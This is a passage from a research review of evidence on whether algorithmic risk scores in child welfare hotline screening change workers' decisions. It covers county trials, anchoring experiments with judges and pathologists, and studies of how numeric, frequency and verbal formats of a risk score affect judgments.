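Showing how much each factor contributed to the score looked more promising in *Sibyl*, but Zytek and colleagues left its effect on decisions to future work. These studies report workers' opinions of the explanations and their expectations about using them, but provide no evidence that explanations change what screeners decide.

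Not all of those expectations suggest more independence from the score. One Allegheny screener said that knowing how the tool reached its score would make them pay more attention to it. That would help when the score is right, but a convincing list of reasons could make a wrong score harder to reject. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend testing explanations, which have sometimes made people's decisions with AI worse in other experiments.

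### How far to trust these accounts

One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed their recommendation. During the observations, however, the same screener planned to close a referral, saw a high score and switched to recommending an investigation. The screener said "I have to recommend it", but was wrong about the rule, because the score was below the level that triggers the high-risk notice.

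The researchers saw screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool, including this one. Seven is too few to estimate how often scores change minds, but this case shows that "never" can't be taken at face value. The screener knew what had caused the change and said so, which means this wasn't unnoticed anchoring.

Anchoring would be much harder to detect by asking screeners. If the nurse's screener is leaning towards closing the referral, sees a score of 16 and begins to find the boyfriend's jail stay more alarming, they may sincerely say that the jail stay decided it. Thinking aloud might not reveal the score's influence either. The same applies to screeners who say they form a view before looking at the score, because seeing it can still change that view.

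Screeners also had reasons to overstate or understate their use of the score. In a small office, someone answering the county's survey might have overstated their use of a tool that management had just introduced. With outside researchers, they might have preferred to stress their independence as professionals. The people interviewed in 2021 don't seem to have kept quiet for fear of managers, since one said they hated the tool. To protect them, Kawakami and colleagues left even code numbers off the most sensitive quotations.

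Screeners' accounts are most reliable where they describe things that researchers could see or that several people reported, such as rerunning scores and worrying about the override meetings. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues for this kind of fieldwork because laboratory studies leave out the deadlines, shortages and office politics that affect real decisions. Analyzing the screening records would not have revealed a screener softening an allegation to keep a score down.

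The county may already have better evidence on whether the score changes screeners' opinions. In the AFST's early years, its software locked each screener's ratings of risk and safety before showing a score that was often wrong. Researchers could compare referrals with the same locked ratings, similar allegations and the same assessed score to see whether screeners recommended investigation more often when the shown score was higher. The comparison would be flawed because the ratings are coarse and the errors weren't random, but it wouldn't depend on screeners noticing or admitting the score's influence.

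## A randomised trial of giving child protection workers a score

Researchers can avoid relying on workers' accounts by randomly choosing some families whose scores workers won't see. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, did this for 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial took place in a large Colorado county, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County. Workers there saw a number with no default attached, so the trial is the best available evidence on whether a number alone makes workers defer to it.

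### The meeting and the screen

In Larimer, teams make the screening decisions. Three or four teams of about five people, each led by a supervisor, met every weekday morning to review new referrals. Someone read the allegation aloud while others looked up the family's history and typed notes into a shared document. One worker, usually the supervisor, then opened the tool and read out the scores. The team talked until everyone agreed on a decision.

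Larimer's tool also scored children from 1 to 20 on their risk of removal and, like the first AFST, did not use the current allegation. The screen showed the highest score most prominently and also listed each child's score. For the nurse's referral, a Larimer team would have seen a large 16, along with scores of 16 for the girl and 13 for her brother. A chart in the corner gave the chance of removal at each score, such as 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. Workers apparently discussed only the 1-to-20 score and never these percentages.

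Unlike Allegheny's protocol notices, the screen did not recommend an action. Managers encouraged teams to check the score, and the training used examples to warn against basing decisions on it alone. Teams wrote the score in their notes for 73% of the children who had been assigned one. The true rate of use may be higher, because some teams probably looked at the score without recording it.

Grimon and Mills randomised households, which kept their assignment if someone reported them again. The tool showed no score for families in the control group. Workers knew about the trial and knew that the families with scores were chosen at random.

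According to the trial's entry in the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials (AEA RCT Registry, 2020), the original plan was to show some teams a score with an explanation, some only a score, some only an explanation and some neither. This would have provided more evidence about displays, but the local partner found it impractical, so the trial compared only a score with no score.

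### Investigations did not follow the score

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not the teams could see a score. Seeing the score also didn't shift their investigations towards children with high scores. In one of the paper's regressions, the screen-in rate in the control group rose by about 0.4 percentage points with each point of the score that the tool would have shown. When teams could see the score, this slight relationship disappeared. The standard error implies that seeing the score could have strengthened the relationship by at most about 0.2 percentage points per point of the score. These figures exclude children recorded as Black, who made up less than 4% of the sample.

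An earlier draft reported that teams followed the score slightly less when they could see it. Grimon and Mills later traced this to 544 children whose referrals had gone to overflow groups that didn't use the tool. The effect disappeared when they excluded those children from the analysis.

In Allegheny, by contrast, screen-ins of the highest-scoring referrals rose after the launch. Larimer's flat result may not be due to its lack of a default, because the counties differed in other ways. A Larimer worker who wanted to follow the score had to persuade the whole team. Colorado law also requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. And 30% of the children with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little.

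The result doesn't rule out that teams deferred to the score on individual referrals. If a team went against its own evidence to investigate one child because of a score of 19 and screen out another because of a score of 3, other decisions could have cancelled these out in the average. The trial also included no deliberately wrong scores, which would have tested deference more directly.

Low scores do seem to have changed decisions for Black children. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores. The gap was 43 percentage points in the main regression, although the paper's text gives 60. With the tool, the gap almost disappeared. But the sample had only 170 Black children, and the reduction was not statistically significant in the version of the analysis that Grimon and Mills had registered in advance.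 If the reduction is real, it is an example of workers using scores to correct their decisions, not necessarily of deferring to them, since Grimon and Mills found no sign that these children came to more harm.

### Fewer hospital visits

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits. They combined these into a harm index, measured in standard deviations.

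| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (by construction) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (a fall of 21%) | 0.068 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 percentage points | 0.004 |

The effect on injuries is uncertain. The 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2% to a fall of 39%, and a 95% interval would include zero. In January 2025, Grimon and Mills reported a fall of 29%, so anyone citing the trial should check which version the number comes from.

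Most of the average benefit may come from very few children. Giving workers access to the score reduced the number of children in the worst 1% of the index, where harm ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean, by about 20. If those 20 would otherwise have averaged about six standard deviations above the mean, they would account for the whole effect. When the researchers counted whether a child had each kind of visit, rather than how many, the effect was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sparing 20 children repeated serious harm would be a large achievement, but much of a result that depends on so few children could be due to luck.

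There are other reasons for caution, most of which the researchers raise themselves:

- **Choice of outcome.** They specified the hospital outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records. They had not decided in advance how to combine them. Other ways of doing so gave similar results, with p-values from 0.045 to 0.100.
- **Faulty randomisation.** A software error overwrote some families' assignments, and the researchers dropped 238 children because of it. The attempted repair moved another 80 from the control group to the score group. On the least favourable assumption about those 80, the effect on the harm index shrinks to −0.041, with a p-value of 0.101.
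- **No change in later reports.** Access to the score had no detectable effect on removals or on new referrals. Grimon and Mills reply that the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals, and that new referrals are a noisy measure because many reporters are unreliable. Referrals from the police, whom they consider more reliable, did fall by 12.5%, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

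### What changed in the discussions

If the score reduced harm without attracting investigations to high-scoring children, teams must have chosen better among children with similar scores. Grimon and Mills tested this by looking at the children teams screened out. Randomisation made the two groups of families alike at the start, and the county didn't investigate these children after the first referral. Less harm among them would therefore mean that teams with the score had picked out more of the endangered children for investigation. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, but this was only marginally significant. Investigators also found existing injuries on about 11% of the children sent to them by teams with the score, compared with 6% of those sent by teams without it.

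The researchers attribute the result to the score summarising a family's history, which let workers spend less effort piecing it together and more interpreting the current allegation in light of it. For the nurse's referral, a team that learned of the 16 immediately might then ask whether the boyfriend still lived there and whether the children had food that night.

The best support for this comes from the harder referrals, where a summary of the records should help most. Nearly all of the reduction in harm was among children whose notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, whose referrals took at least 15 minutes to discuss, or who had recently been to hospital.

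The evidence from the discussions is weaker. With the score available, notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to include words about time or urgency, such as "prior", "new" and "immediate". A statistical model that used the notes' topics to predict whether a team had access to the tool did only slightly better than guessing. In 2022 the researchers told the registry that they particularly wanted to see whether the tool made workers pay more attention to the severity of the allegation, including whether they used more words that suggest an injury. They published word counts for urgency but not for injuries.

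The display offers a simpler explanation for the talk about siblings. Hearing "16 and 13" read aloud reminds the team that there are two children. Allegheny's screen shows a single score for the household, so it gives no such reminder. Grimon and Mills also concede that they can't fully separate the value of the score from its mere presence, since any number on the screen might prompt workers to think about family history.

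For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, workers tried to open it but couldn't. These children fared about the same as the control group, but that doesn't show whether the score helps by informing teams or by reminding them to consider the family's history, because without a number on the screen they had neither the information nor the reminder. The estimate for these children is also too imprecise to exclude a benefit as large as the trial's main effect. Separating the two explanations would require a display that gives workers the reminder without a score.

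### Whether a mandatory rule would have helped

Grimon and Mills used the trial to ask whether Larimer should have adopted a mandatory rule for high scores, like Allegheny's. Among children who scored 20 but were screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and only 0.1 above when they could. They conclude that showing teams the score had already achieved most of what a mandatory rule could.

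That is encouraging for counties that prefer to show a plain number, but the difference is based on a small group and has a p-value of 0.070. Even if average harm was low, some of these children might have benefited from an investigation. The lower rate of injuries just above Allegheny's threshold suggests that a notice can have a benefit beyond that of a number alone.

Grimon and Mills also compared teams that had the score with a hypothetical rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They favoured the rule by assuming that it would leave children no worse off if it skipped an investigation that workers had carried out. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the rule did no better than the teams. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did.

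### Trials in other counties

Douglas County, Colorado, ran a similar trial that randomly chose which teams could see a 1-to-20 score on a dial, again with no required action. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals, some of which were handled by teams with the score. These teams looked at the score only after an initial discussion, and the researchers found only two decisions that a high score had changed.

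Teams in Douglas welcomed high and low scores that matched their view and dismissed middling ones. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When workers disagreed with a score, they usually explained it away. In one referral about suspected neglect, a worker argued that a score of 19 was too high because the child was not malnourished and had made it home from school. Some of these explanations were sensible, since the model didn't take the current allegation into account. But workers never questioned a score they agreed with, which suggests confirmation bias more than a weighing of the tool's limits.

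Both changed decisions moved towards protecting a child. After seeing a score of 16, one team reconsidered cuts that it had been ready to attribute to scratching. After seeing a score of 20 on a sexual abuse referral, another contacted the colleagues who were already investigating the family. A different team worried that a supervisor would overturn its screen-out decision "because of the score", so a score can put some pressure on workers even when it has no default decision attached.

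Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, but they studied so few referrals that they could have missed a modest one. They report that in the full trial, workers with access to the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases. Grimon and Mills note that the pandemic disrupted the full trial and that it was too small to detect effects on children.

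The score seemed to do more good in Larimer, perhaps partly because of when teams saw it. Larimer teams saw the score before their main discussion. Douglas teams had already read the family's history and formed a view when they opened the tool, so it could save them little, if any, searching. This explanation is a guess, because neither trial varied the timing.

Haim and Vaithianathan found a different pattern in a large western county. Because of a technical limit, morning teams could see a score and afternoon teams could not. Access to the score reduced screen-ins of low-risk referrals but had no effect on higher-risk ones, and this effect faded over time. The comparison was not randomised, but with about 130,000 observations it could detect effects that the Colorado trials would miss. Because the effect faded, a short trial that covers only workers' first months with a score may not show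 how they will use it later.

The clearest sign that a score can change decisions comes from investigations, which take place after hotline screening. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, covering 4,752 child referrals, in which supervisors of investigations received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell, which suggests that supervisors used the score well, although children in foster care may also have had fewer referrals because they were no longer at home.

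## Anchoring experiments with experts and with algorithmic advice

In the Colorado trials, a team that moved towards a score of 16 had some reason to do so, because the score came from a working model. In laboratory experiments with students and judges, researchers have instead given people a number that contains no information, so any movement towards it is anchoring. Newer experiments use a computer's real advice, which is closer to hotline screening but makes it harder to tell anchoring from sensible use of the advice.

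### A wheel and a pair of dice

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described the experiment that most later ones copy. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number. The subjects then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who got a 10 and 45 among those who got a 65, which gives an anchoring index of (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. Paying subjects for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

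The wheel experiment is a poor model of hotline screening in two ways. Few people know much about the membership of the United Nations, whereas a screener has a caller's account and a file. The instructions also told subjects to start from the number on the wheel and move up or down to their estimate.

Judges deciding a sentence are a closer match to hotline screeners, since they have case materials and training. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, report a study in which a computer science student playing the prosecutor demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered the lower one, a difference of about a third of the gap between the demands.

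A judge might still assume that the student had some basis for the demand. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack removed that possibility by clearly telling participants that the demand was a random number. Englich describes the procedure in *Blind or Biased?* (2006). Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time, then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation. They marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, and gave their own sentence. Those who had seen the nine-month demand gave higher sentences.

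The judges might not have believed the statement, so a group of junior lawyers rolled dice to produce the demand and wrote it on their own questionnaires. The dice were loaded to give a three or a nine. Afterwards, 79% of the lawyers said the number had been irrelevant to their sentence, but those who rolled a nine gave harsher sentences.

In these German studies, experienced judges' sentences shifted towards the number as much as beginners' did. The experienced judges were more confident in their sentences, but confidence was unrelated to how much the number influenced them. So when an experienced screener says the score makes no difference to their decisions, that is weak evidence that it doesn't.

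### How well the results have held up

The famous experiments were small. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, lists 39 participants for the study with the announced random number and 52 for the dice study. The effects were large, at 0.71 and 0.80 standard deviations, but the confidence interval for the first barely excludes zero.

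In the 16 legal studies that compared a high number with a low one, seeing the high number moved decisions by an average of 0.91 standard deviations. Studies with striking results are easier to publish, and a statistical correction for this reduced the figure to 0.62. Bystranowski and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the original experiments, partly to learn how much publication bias had inflated the results. Lawyers and law students anchored slightly less than lay people (0.84 against 0.94), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

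Outside the law, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 effect sizes and found an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which stayed large after a correction for extensive publication bias. The effect was weaker, and sometimes absent, when the anchor was random, when people had an incentive to be accurate or when researchers tried to counteract the bias. The result on incentives conflicts with Tversky and Kahneman's early finding that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. It suggests that anchoring may be weaker among hotline staff, who have strong reasons to get decisions right.

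The result on random numbers is harder to apply. It suggests that a real model's score would move a screener more than a roll of the dice would, but part of the extra movement would be justified. In the legal studies, numbers that might be relevant to the case, such as one side's demand, had a larger effect (1.08) than irrelevant ones (0.72), though this difference was not statistically significant either.

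### What a 17 might do to a screener

Suppose the nurse's screener would have rated the family 10 without the tool, but the screen shows a 17. Psychologists have proposed several explanations of how seeing the 17 could affect the screener's rating, and they imply that different safeguards should work.

Tversky and Kahneman explain anchoring as insufficient adjustment. The screener starts at 17, moves down while thinking of reasons why it is too high, and stops too early, perhaps at 13. To illustrate this, they gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. If this explanation is right, a screener with more time should move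 further from 17.

Englich objects that a believable number gives people no reason to adjust, and a score of 17 is believable for a family with a recent jail stay. She and her colleagues favour an explanation based on selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. The screener asks whether the family could be a 17 and looks for facts that would fit. The screener remembers the boyfriend's jail stay and the empty kitchen, but not the grandmother who feeds the children every evening. The evidence that comes to mind most easily during the decision therefore supports the score. More time might not help, because the screener could spend it finding more support for the score.

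In a test of this, lawyers rolled the loaded dice and then sorted words as incriminating or exculpatory as quickly as they could. Those whose roll produced a high demand sorted the incriminating words faster than those whose roll produced a low one.

Selective recall also suggests a way to protect screeners. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, found no anchoring when the judgment brought to mind the same information as the comparison with the anchor. A screener who had already gone through everything relevant would then recall little more on seeing the 17.

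Neither explanation has held up well in later replications. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Harris and colleagues failed in 2019 to repeat a key result behind selective recall. Englich's review also cited evidence that numbers flashed too briefly to notice can act as anchors, but FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* reports that a study with a very large sample failed to reproduce the effect.

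In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) consider selective recall refuted, partly because of Bahník's own later work. They tested the prediction about time in four experiments with 898 people. In one, participants estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number twice or half the true length. The numbers moved the estimates by more than 1,500 kilometres on average, and a time limit made no significant difference. The limit roughly halved the time people took, but they reported feeling hardly more rushed, so it was a weak test of pressure. They found no effect of time in the other three experiments either.

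A third explanation, scale distortion, matters most for a hotline. Bystranowski and colleagues describe it as a change in how people use the response scale, not in what they believe. A screener would have the same opinion of the family but would rate "fairly worrying" as a 13 instead of a 10.

| Explanation | Would more time reduce the pull of the 17? | Would the 17 change a yes-or-no decision? |
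|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Yes | Yes, in borderline cases |
| Selective recall | Not necessarily | Yes, because it changes which evidence the screener considers |
| Scale distortion | No clear prediction | No, or hardly |

Evidence from mock civil trials is mixed on whether an anchor changes what people believe or only how they use the scale. Bystranowski and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Chapman and Bornstein in which a larger claim for compensation raised the award without changing how serious the participants thought the injury was, which fits scale distortion. But Englich cites the same study for the finding that a larger claim also changed a belief about the facts, making people think it more likely that the defendant had caused the injury.

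### Pathologists with a computer's estimate

Hotline screeners are given the risk score as real advice, so experiments with real advice matter more for hotlines than experiments with random numbers from dice rolls. In one of the best recent experiments, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images under time pressure.

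The experts were more accurate with the AI, but at a rate of about 7%, they were right alone and then agreed with a wrong AI estimate the second time. Rosbach and colleagues use this rate as their measure of automation bias, and reviews of other medical specialties have found similar rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% may be a little high as a measure of the AI's influence, since an expert who judges the same image twice will sometimes be right the first time and wrong the second without any advice.

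Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much the pathologists' final answers depended on each source. The AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the pathologist's own earlier one. They take this as confirmation of anchoring bias, which the result does not establish. The pathologists did better with the AI, so they had good reason to give it considerable weight. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about 50% is generally rational for honest, independent advice. By that standard, the pathologists gave the AI about the right weight on average, and the harm came from not recognising when it was wrong.

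Earlier studies cited in the paper found that people move about 30% of the way towards advice from another person or system, so they tend to give it too little weight. General practitioners with an AI assessment of cancer risk moved 54% of the way. The 30% and the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune measure different things, though they are similar in size. The 30% is how far people moved from an answer they already had, while the 0.36 is a gap between groups whose members may have had no answer until they saw the number.

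Time pressure made the pathologists rely on the AI more. They did not overturn correct judgments more often, but when the AI misled them, their answers were further from the truth. Time made no difference in the river experiment, but the advice there, unlike the AI's, was uninformative. A hurried expert's own estimate is less reliable, so relying on a useful system is reasonable, though it leads to larger errors when the system is wrong. Other studies of automation have found less reliance under time pressure, so rushed screeners won't necessarily follow the score more.

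Experience had a different effect here than among the German judges. Pathologists with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because agreement with it had made them confident. The study had 28 participants, so these patterns are all tentative.

### Judging first and seeing the score later

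If the danger is that screeners start from the score, an agency can have them record their own judgment before they see it. Allegheny's original procedure did this and locked the ratings afterwards. In the best-known test of this approach, an online experiment with lay people, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton showed participants a defendant's profile and asked them to predict the risk of re-arrest. One group saw an algorithm's prediction together with the question. The other group made their own prediction first, then saw the algorithm's and could revise theirs. The researchers concluded that the order made little difference.

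*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) disputes that conclusion. It compared each group with a perfectly rational person who had the same information. The best achievable result differed between the two groups, so comparing their raw performance was misleading. By this measure, participants who judged first came closer to the ideal amount of reliance on the algorithm in both tasks the paper analysed. This supports judging first, but the participants were online workers who had a short profile and no file to search.

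*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a simpler test of order. Participants saw an anchor either before or after reading background information about a quantity, then estimated the quantity. Those who saw the anchor first moved about 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value, compared with 68% for those who read first. The paper gives the difference as 0.52 standard deviations, but its means and spreads imply about 0.8, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

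The equivalent for a screener is to read the file before running the tool. This is less demanding than writing down a rating, and most of Allegheny's screeners said they already read the file first.

Courtroom research suggests that the first number people hear can weaken the effect of a later one. In a study that Englich describes, the prosecution asked for a sentence of three or nine months and the defence always asked for one month. The prosecution's demand influenced the sentence as usual when the prosecution spoke first, but not when the defence did. Similarly, screeners who rate a family before seeing the score might be less influenced by it, but only because their own rating would become an anchor. If they had misjudged the family, a correct score would then be less likely to change their decision.

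Whether that trade is worth making depends on who is usually more accurate. Suppose again that the screener and the score are each right on average and err independently. If *w* is the weight the screener gives the score, then

typical error of the final rating = √[(1 − *w*)² × (screener's error)² + *w*² × (score's error)²]

The table applies this to a screener who typically misses by 4 points with a score that misses by 2, and to the reverse.

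| Weight given to the score | Screener misses by 4, score by 2 | Screener misses by 2, score by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the score) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies the score) | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In the first case, a procedure that makes screeners move only 30% of the way from their own view toward the score leaves them worse off than if they had copied the score. In the second, the same procedure gives nearly the best result possible. An agency therefore has to know something about its screeners' accuracy before it can tell whether less agreement with the score would be an improvement.

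Having screeners judge a case before they see the score also takes time and can reduce their goodwill. Rating a case takes little time for a screener who has read the file, but locking the rating, as Allegheny did, can make it embarrassing for screeners to change their minds later, which discourages them from doing so. Showing the score only after the screener has read the file, as in Douglas County, can't reduce the time spent reading.

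A more drastic design keeps the score hidden until the screener asks for it. Allegheny's screeners click to run the tool, but county rules require them to, so they don't have this choice. Making the score optional would spare screeners a number they don't want and might make those who ask for it think about what they want from it. But the screeners who ask will mostly be those who feel unsure. The German judges' confidence was unrelated to how biased they were, so an agency can't count on screeners to ask for the score in the cases where they are wrong. Showing a score of 19 automatically would help a confident screener who is about to close a dangerous case more than making the score available on request.

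### From the laboratory to the hotline

In most anchoring experiments, participants give a number, while a screener chooses whether to investigate. Röseler and colleagues tested a choice between two answers in one experiment, where sixty people saw a grid of letters for two seconds and picked which of two numbers was the correct count of the letter "b". On some trials they first got a true but unhelpful hint, such as that there were more than 15, and the wrong option was always the one closer to the number in the hint.

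The hints had no statistically significant effect, but the researchers had planned for 100 participants, and the estimate is imprecise. If people were right about 59% of the time without a hint, the data are compatible with anything from 51% to 62% with one. Participants also chose between two numbers rather than deciding whether to act, so a hotline can learn little from this experiment alone.

A strong effect on screeners' ratings may appear in hotline records as only a small change in the screen-in rate, concentrated among borderline families. Suppose a screener investigates any family they rate above 12, and a score of 17 moves each rating 36% of the way towards it, as the wheel of fortune did. A family they would have rated 10 ends up at 12.5 and gets an investigation. A family they would have rated 5 ends up at 9.3 and doesn't, and a family they would have rated 14 would have been investigated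 anyway. The score changes the outcome only for families they would have rated between about 9.2 and 12.

In the German studies, the prosecutor's number influenced the judges' sentences even though the judges, like screeners, had other evidence, including witness statements and expert opinions. One experiment varied whether the defence made strong or weak arguments. The prosecution's number detectably affected participants' sentences, but the strength of the defence's arguments did not, even though participants could tell which arguments were strong. Unlike the judges in the experiments, a screener who is unsure can look for more information by opening another file or calling the school back. That may help explain how Allegheny's screeners coped with scores that were too low.

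Confirmation bias of the kind seen in Douglas County could undo this advantage if it affects how screeners search for information. A screener who is inclined to investigate and sees a score of 17 may stop searching. This would not show up as anchoring in an experiment that gives everybody the same fixed set of documents.

A second person's review may also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. In a study Englich describes, defence lawyers read a rape case that included a prosecutor's demand for a sentence of 12 or 34 months. Those who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own clients, and none said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor. The researchers then gave each recommendation, with the prosecutor's demand, to a new group of judges and prosecutors acting as judges. The demand affected the final sentences mainly through the defence's recommendation, which the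 new participants could have mistaken for an independent view.

An Allegheny supervisor is in a similar position, seeing both a score and a recommendation from a screener who saw the same score. If a score of 17 moved the screener towards investigating, the recommendation adds little to the score, though the two can look like separate reasons to agree. The county could reduce this double counting by showing supervisors the screener's ratings from before the score appeared, next to the recommendation made after it.

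## Experiments that compare numbers, categories and colours

To test how the format of a risk score affects people, researchers keep the risk the same and change only how they express it, whereas in anchoring experiments they change the number itself. For example, the five-year-old girl in the nurse's referral has a 13% chance of removal. A screener could instead read that courts remove 13 of every 100 children like her, that she scores 16 out of 20, or that she is "high risk".

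Most of these experiments are about violence by psychiatric patients or offenders. The participants were usually jurors or forensic clinicians (who assess such people for hospitals and courts). None were hotline screeners, and no published experiment seems to have had screeners judge the same referral with its score in different forms. The results show which features of a display can change a decision, but the effects at a hotline could be larger or smaller.

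### Percentages and frequencies

The best-known experiment is in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000). It asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to imagine supervising a mental health facility and deciding whether to discharge a patient who had been assessed by a psychologist whose opinion they respected. Some read that patients like him had a 20% probability of committing a violent act in the first months after discharge, and others read that 20 of every 100 such patients would commit one. *Affect and Deliberation* (Peters, 2020) reports that 21.3% of the clinicians who read the percentage refused to discharge him, compared with 40.6% of those who read the frequency. The odds of refusal were 2.5 times as high with the frequency, although both formats described the same risk.

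Like a hotline supervisor, the clinicians had to make a decision with someone else's estimate in front of them. When asked for their thoughts about a similar patient, some of those who had read "10%" wrote that very few people are violent. One who had read "1 out of 10" wrote that "he could be the 1 out of 10". In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) suggest that a frequency makes people picture the violent patients and forget the others. They compare this to an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10, although they knew their chances were worse.

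A screener might likewise find "13 of every 100 children" more alarming than "13%". The experiment shows that professionals' decisions can depend on a difference in wording that adds no information about the patient. It can't show which wording would lead to better decisions, because nobody knows whether Mr Jones should have gone home.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a later survey of 226 clinical psychologists, found that frequencies made them more cautious only if they worked in forensic facilities. A vivid description of the violence also made this group more cautious. Screeners, too, hear about serious harm every day, so they may react as the forensic psychologists did, but this is a guess. Pighin and colleagues (2023) studied choices between a sure loss and a gamble, and found that the way they wrote a frequency no longer affected people's choices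 when one option was clearly better. If hotline decisions work the same way, the wording would matter most for borderline referrals.

Slovic and colleagues also varied the scale on which clinicians gave their own estimates. Clinicians judged patients less likely to harm someone when the scale had more options for small probabilities. Slovic and Monahan (1994) had found this earlier, in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, and in the 2000 paper the effect persisted even after clinicians were taught to make such judgments. If an agency has screeners record an estimate before they see the score, a form that offers 1%, 2% and 5% would probably produce lower estimates than one that starts at 10%, so some of the disagreement between screeners and the model could come from the form.

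### Words against percentages

*Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*, from Palo Alto University, summarises a 2014 experiment in which Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues tested the effect of replacing a number with a category. The 211 participants, who had all reported for jury duty, read about a sexual offender with either a low score (1) or a high score (6) on the Static-99R, a widely used tool for predicting whether such offenders will reoffend. They saw the result as a category in words, as his risk compared with other sexual offenders, or as the percentage of similar offenders who had reoffended. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how likely he was to reoffend, how dangerous he was and how strongly they supported the strictest supervision.

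Participants who saw a category rated the high scorer as clearly riskier than the low scorer, while those who saw percentages rated the two nearly the same. This is a good argument for categories, since a precise figure is little use to people who can't tell whether it is high or low. But whoever set the cut-offs had already made part of the participants' judgment for them by deciding what counted as high.

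Low scores had less influence. Participants who saw one tended to call the result unimportant and hard to understand. Nearly all participants expected the offender to reoffend, so a low score contradicted their expectations. Screeners who already think a family is high-risk might dismiss a low-risk notice for the same reason.

Categories can affect verdicts as well as ratings. In *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, mock jurors decided whether to confine a sexual offender whose Static-99R result was at one of four levels. They chose confinement more often at higher levels, but only when they saw a verbal label. The jurors seemed to sort the four levels into just "low" and "high". An agency that adds a "moderate" or "very high" category may therefore not get finer judgments.

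Labels without numbers can also make people overestimate the risk. For *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019) recruited 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Each heard one of six recorded versions of a psychologist's testimony about a defendant. Participants who heard only that he was "medium risk", or only what interventions he needed, greatly overestimated his chance of violence. Those who also heard a percentage gave lower estimates. Explaining the percentage with a bar chart and a medical example made no further difference.

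Allegheny's high-risk notice leaves out the number, like the versions that led to the worst overestimates. The experiment gives some reason to think that restoring the number would make screeners' beliefs about risk more accurate. It gives less reason to expect their decisions to change, because the participants' choices about sentencing and release didn't vary with the format. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of the experiment, notes that the seriousness of the crime may have hidden an effect of format on those choices.

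Former jurors overestimated a defendant's risk even when an expert gave it as a percentage. In Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues' *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard* (2019), the expert put the defendant's chance of reoffending at 17% within seven years and 31% within ten. The 103 former jurors gave estimates ranging from about 40% to 62%. Those who had heard the expert's numbers gave the lowest ratings.

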